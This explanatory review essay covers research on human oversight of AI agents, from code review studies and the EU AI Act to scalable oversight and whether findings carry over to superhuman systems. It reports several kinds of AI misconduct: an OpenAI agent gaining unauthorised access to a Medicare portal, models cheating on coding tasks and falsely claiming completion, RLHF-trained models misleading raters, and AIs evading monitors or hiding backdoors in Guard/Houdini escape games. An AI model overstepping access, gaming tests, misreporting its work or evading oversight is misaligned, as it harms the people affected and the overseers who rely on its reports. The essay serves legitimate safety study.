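Researchers have to know where the errors are to find out which ones people miss. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who knew at least basic Python each complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed an automatic check and a comment pointed out the fault. In the last two, it passed the check but had a hidden fault. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

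Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution four or five out of five, so an employer couldn't have found the bad reviews by asking people how sure they were. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. This doesn't prove that slower checking is better, because repairing a fault also takes time. People who found the fault also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Counting keystrokes could therefore be a misleading way to measure an overseer's attention.

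An obvious failure may briefly make people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had a visible fault, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and some faults were much harder to find than others, so this result needs repeating.

Feedback on missed faults looks more promising. After participants saw how their first three solutions had performed, the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% in those three to 51% in the last three. Practice may explain some of the improvement. An employer could give similar feedback by planting known faults in ordinary work.

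The agent's code was faulty in two thirds of the tasks, which is probably far more often than at most workplaces. Research on rare targets suggests that people would miss a larger share of faults if faults were rare. But professional developers know their own programs better than these participants knew theirs, which should help them catch faults.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues studied Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent browses the web, in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). Users can edit the agent's plan, take over the browser, approve irreversible actions and check the final answer. In the first of three studies, 12 people supervised several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the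 price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none arrived at the right answer.

The researchers then tried different summaries of the agent's work. People recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the questions differed between the designs, but participants' explanations support it, as they often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent had gone about the task in a reasonable way.

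In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an interface that spelled out requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster (g = −0.65), but their accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than before (g = 0.85). The study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy.

### Review when code doubles

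In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues usually review before merging it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

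By the end, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. The average active developer was producing 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%.

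These percentages don't show how the absolute numbers changed. For every 100 pull requests the company had before, it later had about 310, which would divide roughly as follows.

| Human review | Of 100 before | Of 310 later |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | about 65 |
| Approval without a comment | about 50 | about 145 |
| None | 11 | about 100 |

People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, so they had not stopped reviewing. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Some of this increase was a management decision, because the company began to let automated reviewers approve certain changes. Approvals without comments are also hard to interpret, since the reviewer may have read the change carefully or not at all.

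He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against the worst fears, but developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, so faults like those Dissanayake's participants missed might not show up in these figures for months.

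The results come from one company that was unusually keen on AI and had given its engineers a public target. In a wider sample of open-source AI projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no traces of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests that did. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few prolific people may account for it.

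Automated code review does not clearly reduce the burden on human reviewers. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) thought it improved quality and speed, but those who used it reported no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. This could be because teams with the longest review queues are the most likely to adopt it.

### The Medicare portal

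Reviewing an agent's finished work cannot prevent harm if the agent has already acted on someone else's computer. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme.

According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), documents presented to the Australian parliament date the OpenAI agent's access to 19 June. People at OpenAI had noted it by 12 August, and the company emailed the government on 10 September. OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done and at least another 29 to tell the government.

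More attentive reviewers or better alarms might have shortened the first delay. The second delay came after people knew about the breach, so it depended on who was responsible for reporting it and how quickly they had to.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay and said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had not detected the breach. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. One incident cannot show how common such delays are, and breaches that nobody notices go unrecorded.

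### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, education, lending and medical devices. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not help much, since the students whom Skitka taught about automation bias still followed many of the wrong instructions.

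When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. In Skitka's experiment, pairs of students did no better than individuals, but each pair worked together, so the experiment doesn't show whether separate checks would help.

In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg points out that the EU AI Act contains few technical specifications and leaves developers to decide which oversight measures are appropriate. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but people who use AI privately have no such duty.

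The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Even then, an agent that writes ordinary business software will usually fall outside the high-risk categories.

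### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that such policies can do harm. He examined 41 of them and concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight they require, and that the policies therefore give agencies and software companies a false sense of security and make it easier to adopt flawed systems.

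A welfare office might want to use fraud-detection software that often accuses innocent people. Critics would ask whether the office should use it at all, but if a rule requires human oversight, the office can reply that a caseworker checks every accusation. If the caseworker has two minutes per case and approves nearly everything, the check protects few people, but the office can still blame the caseworker when something goes wrong.

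Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the proposal before the agency adopted the algorithm.

Some evidence suggests that people can oversee algorithms. In 2020, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had sometimes made the software display the wrong risk score. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. They also had other information about the families, which many overseers would lack.

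The legal scholar Johann Laux accepted in 2024 that overseers are unreliable, but drew a different conclusion from Green's. Democracies limit officials' power and have other people check their work because they don't assume that officials are competent and honest, and Laux thinks institutions could treat human overseers of AI with the same distrust. Langer and his colleague Sarah Sterz instead try to specify when oversight can work, arguing that an overseer needs enough control over the system, enough knowledge of the situation and suitable intentions.

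Neither response rebuts Green's point about legitimacy. An overseer who catches 39% of faults, as Dissanayake's participants did, is worth having if the system would be used anyway, but is a poor reason to adopt a system that would be unacceptable without an overseer. If an agency had to provide evidence in advance, as Green demands, it would have to find out which situation it was in.

### A field forms around oversight

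In the summer of 2025, researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law spent a week on these problems at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. A group discussing human factors there described some of its subject as "old human factors wine in a new bottle". Langer and colleagues list 29 participants, nearly all from universities or public research institutes and only one from a large technology company, Microsoft.

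Gaube and colleagues' 2026 framework came out of this seminar. They judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This test is stricter than checking whether a person was present or clicked a button, but it is hard to apply when serious harms are rare, so researchers will often have to measure something else, such as the share of known faults that overseers catch.

Besides handover and error detection, Gaube and colleagues describe synergy, a more demanding way to reduce harm in which overseers correct errors without interfering with good outputs, up to the point of complementarity.

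Under the framework, an overseer must have the relevant information available, notice it, and interpret it correctly. Dissanayake's participants could see the code and the requirements, so a fuller display might not have helped. Some ran only generic checks that could not reveal the fault, and others misread evidence of it. In the aquarium task, however, the correct price for a child was sometimes missing.

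Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template for planning oversight and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem for the other to handle. These were planning exercises and did not test whether people who use the template catch more errors.

Several of the problems they leave open apply directly to agents:

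- Real-time oversight may be infeasible when many agents interact, so developers may have to restrict what the agents can do before they start.
- Relying on AI may erode the skills people need to oversee it, as Bainbridge warned about automation in general.
- Employers may reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.
- Regulators don't yet have good ways to test whether oversight meets legal requirements.
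- Attackers may target the overseers or their tools.

Public money supports much of this field. Gaube and her co-authors acknowledge grants from the German Research Foundation, the European Commission, Research Ireland, the Dutch Research Council, the British Academy and Singapore's National Research Foundation, among others. They also mention private money, including a grant from the Daimler and Benz Foundation and contributions from two media companies to a Dutch project. They list no grant from Coefficient Giving or any other existential-risk funder. At the end of the seminar, the group discussed applying for more European and Australian grants.

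## Do findings about people overseeing today's AI carry over to superhuman systems?

The programmers who missed hidden faults in Dissanayake's experiment could have found them, because the code was simple enough for a careful person to check. Someone overseeing a system far more capable than any human would often lack the knowledge to find its mistakes. Findings about people overseeing present systems may therefore not hold for such a system, which is probably the best reason a funder could have for leaving research on human overseers to others.

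### The argument against funding the research

The argument goes as follows.

1. Future AI systems will know more and reason better than the people overseeing them.
2. Developers will train these systems on human judgments, so the systems will learn to exploit the weaknesses in those judgments. Or the systems will have aims of their own and mislead people on purpose.
3. Experiments with weaker systems that aren't trying to fool anyone reveal little about how people would do in that situation.
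4. Such experiments therefore buy little safety, and the money should go elsewhere.

Nearly everyone who works on scalable oversight accepts the first premise, since the field exists to deal with it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) goes further and suggests that the arguments for a superintelligent system's safety may rest on concepts no person can follow. It also gives the most developed account of how training exploits human judgment. Open Philanthropy covered both halves of the second premise in its 2025 request for proposals, which asked for work on models that exploit their raters' mistakes and models that try to sabotage their developers.

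In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell conceded much of the third premise. They wanted results from debates between people to hold for debates between future AI systems, and called this "a hard ask".

But these writers do not draw that conclusion. Irving is an author of both papers, which call for experiments with people. Open Philanthropy prefers studies in which a model exploits human errors. This fits the argument, although Open Philanthropy did not give it as a reason.

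### Irving and Askell's worries and replies

Irving and Askell worried mainly that an experiment would make a bad oversight method look good. This could happen with human debaters because a person who dislikes lying, or has had little practice, will lie badly, so the honest side will win more easily than it would against an AI system trained to win. Researchers can train the debaters first, but may have to retrain or replace them whenever the task changes.

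"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" predicts that AI training methods will change, perhaps so much that nobody will use debate, but argues that knowledge about people would still be partly useful: "The algorithms may change; humans will not." This argument is good for limits such as memory and attention, but weaker for accuracy, which depends on what people are judging as well as on the people.

Their other replies are about which results to look for. Suppose judges are right after 80% of debates under one set of rules and 70% under another. The 80% may not hold with stronger debaters, but the first set of rules may still be better, and a developer choosing between them only needs to know which is better. It is also enough for researchers to narrow the choice to a few methods and test those when better AI systems arrive.

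Later experiments give this idea mixed support. In Khan's study, debate's advantage over a single AI consultant grew as the AI systems became more persuasive. But in the example based on Rahman's results, the consultant overtook debate when the AI was right three quarters of the time instead of half. In Jain's fact-checking study, search results and quotations helped raters at first but no longer did by a later round. The ranking of methods can therefore change long before AI systems become superhuman.

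Irving and Askell thought negative results would be easier to trust than positive ones, because they expected oversight to get harder as AI improves. People who can't recognise an amateur's lies probably won't recognise an expert's. Learning early that a method fails would also leave more time to try others or slow dangerous development. However, debate may fail because the debaters are too weak to help the judge. Written arguments did not help Parrish's judges in 2022, but longer debates with skilled debaters helped other judges a year later. A negative result is more likely to hold as AI improves if the judges caused the failure.

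Developers can also train judges, dismiss those who do badly, and stop AI systems from answering questions that people can't judge. Most psychologists don't have this freedom. For example, a psychologist studying how people normally behave can't train them first.

### Models trained to convince raters

Researchers can test part of the second premise now by training a model on human approval and measuring whether people become easier to fool. In the best-known attempt, a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, RLHF made wrong answers and faulty programs more convincing. With a reward model built specially for questions about long stories, people accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%, and their overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%. In the programming task, evaluators spent an average of 558 seconds on each of the retrained model's programs, compared with 540 seconds before, so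 they had not become lazier.

Wen and colleagues also tested a detector on their own model. A similar detector had identified a deliberately sabotaged model's faulty programs almost perfectly, but theirs did little better than guessing. This supports the third premise, because a type of safeguard that worked on one kind of misleading model failed on another.

The experiment looks less convincing since Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code and reran part of the training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the software had cut each story to a few hundred tokens (word fragments), although the average story had about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was given none of the story. Because the language model could rarely work out the right answer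 and the reward model could not recognise it, the language model had little to learn except how to sound right. In the rerun, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while the original model's had stayed near 50%. When they took the story away again and kept the other changes, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. So the original result depended on more than the missing story.

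Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three training setups and did not repeat the tests with people. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. In the LessWrong version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

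In a reply included in the same post, the original team says that cutting long texts is common in popular training software and that many companies can't afford to do otherwise. They hid the story from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check long documents. Simulating this is reasonable, but their paper had described its training as standard practice without mentioning the missing text.

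The tests still show that a model that has learned to sound right can fool people, but they are no longer good evidence that competent RLHF produces such a model. Neither team tested the case most like a superhuman system, in which the model has read the whole story and the judge has not. The model and the judge both lacked the text in the original experiment and both had it in the corrected one.

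Chandna and colleagues accept the general danger and say that it has already appeared in commercial products trained on users' feedback. As further evidence, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating, up 48% from before. In a test about marketing products, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements. The increase in misleading language does not show how many people believed it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when a bias in preference data makes a trained model agree with its users too readily. To check for those conditions, a developer would have to measure the raters' biases.

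### Errors that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which AI agents gradually take over the research needed to make their successors safe. Each generation of agents would help estimate the probability that the next is secretly pursuing aims of its own. The researchers argue that this estimate could be disastrously wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

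One of their reasons is that training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Suppose an agent's work contains 80 errors of a kind that reviewers catch 90% of the time, such as crashes, and 20 of a kind they catch 10% of the time, such as bad assumptions. If training eliminates each error that a reviewer catches, about 8 errors of the first kind and 18 of the second would remain.

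| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 74% |
| After training | 8 | 18 | 35% |

The reviewers still catch each kind of error at the same rate, and the work contains far fewer errors. But an employer who relied on the original 74% would greatly overestimate the share of remaining errors that the reviewers catch. In this example, the two separate rates carry over to the new system, but their average does not. Real training could be worse, because the agent might also develop new kinds of errors.

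Bowkis and colleagues expect some of these errors to be strange. An agent might store a test for deception in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it. Reviewers could also reach the wrong conclusion when every individual result is sound. Ten papers suggesting that a system is safe are much weaker evidence if they all depend on the same doubtful assumption than if they are independent.

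In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but here the first sign of one might be the behaviour of a dangerous system already in use.

This case rests mostly on reasoning, and the examples from current models support only part of it. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from AI companies showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished such tasks 29% of the time. These figures show that the models make serious errors. But because people detected these errors, the figures can't show that errors are concentrated where reviewers fail to look.

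Bowkis and colleagues think that better training, better interfaces and structured discussion among judges would probably not be enough, because human judgment is fundamentally limited. They still want people to judge the smaller questions that a scalable oversight method breaks a large one into. If they are right, the methods they hope will work still need research on human judges, even though that research is not enough by itself.

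### How the capability gap changes oversight

A funder would worry less about transfer if researchers knew how quickly oversight gets worse as the overseen system improves. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured this in four games in which one AI system, the "Guard", tries to oversee another, the "Houdini", which tries to escape oversight. The researchers gave each system an Elo rating for each role, as in chess. A Guard with a 200-point lead wins about 76% of the time. If the Houdini then improves by 400 points and the Guard does not improve, the Guard wins only 24% of the time.

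They then compared these ratings with each system's general ability, which they estimated from users' votes on a public chatbot-comparison site.

- In **Debate**, better judges did better, but better debaters were no more successful at defeating the judge.
- In **Backdoor Code**, the Houdini hid malicious behaviour in a program and the Guard looked for it. Houdinis gained much more from general ability than Guards did.
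- In **Mafia**, a party game about finding a secret killer, both sides improved with general ability, but the Guards improved faster.
- In **Wargames**, a simulated AI system tried to escape from a company. Only the Guards improved.

The Backdoor Code result is less alarming than it sounds, because stronger Houdinis mainly wrote more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to notice than those of weaker Houdinis.

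Unlike an AI Guard, a human one would not improve whenever a company released a new model. If the pattern in Debate held for people, a judge who wins 76% of the time today would keep doing so against better debaters. In a game like Backdoor Code, the same person would win less and less often as the AI improved. Engels and colleagues did not test people, so these are only predictions, but they suggest that researchers should measure how people's performance changes as the gap in ability between them and the AI grows, as well as how good it is today.

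*FormalJudge* (2026) also found that the effect of the gap depends on the judge's task. When AI judges simply assessed whether an agent was being deceptive, they became less accurate as the agents grew from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. A small judge stayed accurate when it only extracted basic facts and a logic program drew the conclusion. This resembles the finding that people benefit more from quotations than from an AI's verdict, although *FormalJudge* had no human participants.

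People might not have to oversee the most capable systems directly. In nested oversight, they check a system only slightly more capable than they are, that system helps check the next, and so on. Findings about people would then have to carry over only to the first step. But every later step depends on the first, and the risks accumulate, as they did in Ought's multi-step arguments.

Engels and colleagues estimated the chance that such a chain would work when the final system was 400 points ahead in general ability, enough for users to prefer its answers about 91% of the time. The chance was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. These figures come from simplified games and are not estimates of the risk of a real system escaping, but they are far too low to assume that nesting solves the problem.

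### Which findings are likely to last

Some findings about people depend much more than others on the AI system they were overseeing.

| Finding | Likely to hold for superhuman systems? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People lose attention during long, uneventful monitoring and can keep only so much in mind | Probably | These limits belong to the person |
| People defer to advice and look for evidence that confirms it | Probably, but the size of the effect will change | It depends on how persuasive and how accurate the system is |
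| One oversight method works better than another | Sometimes | The ranking may change with the system's abilities |
| People catch a certain share of a particular system's errors | Probably not | A new system makes different errors |

Even the findings in the first row need some care. A system trying to avoid detection could wait until its overseer was tired, or hide one harmful action among thousands of harmless ones. The overseer's limits would be the same as in the vigilance experiments, but the harm could be much greater than those experiments suggest, because the skips of Mackworth's clock were not timed to avoid detection.

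The findings in the last row are still useful to a company that employs people to check that system. They are a poor use of money for a funder who cares only about superhuman AI, unless the researchers repeat the measurements with several systems and learn how the share changes.

### Replacing people with AI overseers

In another version of the transfer argument, human limits stop mattering because AI systems do the overseeing. In 2019 Irving and Askell thought developers might need tens of thousands of people to make tens of millions of short judgments. AI systems now make many such judgments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says people cannot approve every action an agent takes during long tasks. It recommends that people make decisions at points chosen according to the risk, alongside AI-assisted oversight. Agents that prove reliable would need fewer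 approvals.

Somebody would still have to establish that the agents and their AI overseers are reliable. Suppose a company tests two AI overseers against human labels, 10% of which are wrong. An overseer that is always right would score 90%, while one that copies the human labels, mistakes included, would score 100%. The company would choose the worse overseer and wouldn't know it without studying the errors in its labels.

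AI overseers can also make oversight circular. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) warns that if AI systems help build the monitors and logging software that later oversee AI, those tools are no longer an independent safeguard. It also criticises the original safety case for assuming, rather than showing, that human oversight would work. The reviewers expect people to trust AI more and check it less over time, and they doubt that review capacity will grow as fast as the amount of AI-written work.

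*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by providing better monitoring tools or widen it by producing more work to check, so using AI overseers does not guarantee enough oversight.

People may also notice things that a second AI system would miss. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* compares groups of three human raters with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 3,957 questions related to safety. The raters were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%. On 12.7% of the questions, the raters were right and Sonnet was wrong, so the best possible score from choosing between their answers was 78.0%. On questions set aside for testing, the best possible score was 78% to 79% for people paired with either Sonnet or Google's Gemini, and 74.9% for the two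 models paired with each other.

These results make replacement look worse than it would often be, because the researchers chose kinds of questions AI systems found difficult. Their automatic methods for choosing between the person's answer and the AI's also failed to capture most of the benefit of having both, averaging 0.3 percentage points worse than the better of the two alone. Help from AI seemed to make people less useful as a check, since raters who chose from a list of AI-suggested answers were right on 20.6% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% for unassisted raters.

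AI overseers also need to know what people want. Irving and Askell argued that AI systems can learn about the world from books and the internet, but need human judgments to distinguish good behaviour from bad. An AI system might correctly predict that a new monitoring rule would prevent ten security breaches a year but expose employees' private messages. Somebody would have to ask the employees to learn whether they would accept that trade-off.

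These replies justify some kinds of human research better than others. A small group validating an AI overseer could spend weeks on a few hundred cases, so findings about tired people watching a constant stream of actions would matter less. Research on whether the group's members share the same blind spots, and whether a question's wording changes what they say they want, would be more relevant.

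### Experiments that could settle the dispute

The most direct test, which would fill the gap in the work by Wen and by Chandna, would be to give a language model the whole story, give its raters only part of it, and train the model on the raters' approval. Researchers would measure how often new raters catch each kind of error before and after training. If the model learned to tell the truth anyway, the second premise would look weaker. If people's ability to catch each kind of error collapsed, even the more detailed measurements from today's systems would be a poor guide to superhuman systems.

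Another team could have the same judges use several oversight methods with a series of increasingly capable models. If Irving and Askell's hope is right, the methods will rank in roughly the same order even as accuracy changes. Someone who doubts that findings transfer should expect the order to change often. Researchers could start cheaply by writing down which results of older debate experiments they expect to hold, then repeating those experiments with newer debaters.

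Bowkis and colleagues propose testing non-experts on questions that experts can answer, much like the sandwiching experiments Recchia worked on. They also suggest having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while a second, AI-assisted team looks for them. This would test people against deliberate deception, which most studies of automation bias leave out. For more realistic material, researchers could use completed projects too recent for the AI system to have learned their results.

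Researchers could use chess to test oversight methods with advisers that are already superhuman. Two chess programs could present arguments for different moves, one much worse than the other, and an amateur would judge between them. The experimenters could then check the answer with a stronger program. By varying the strength of the programs and the judge, they could measure how quickly each oversight method fails as the gap in skill grows. Success would prove little about harder subjects, because a chess position has none of the vagueness of a safety assessment. But a method that failed even in chess would be a bad candidate for overseeing a superhuman researcher.
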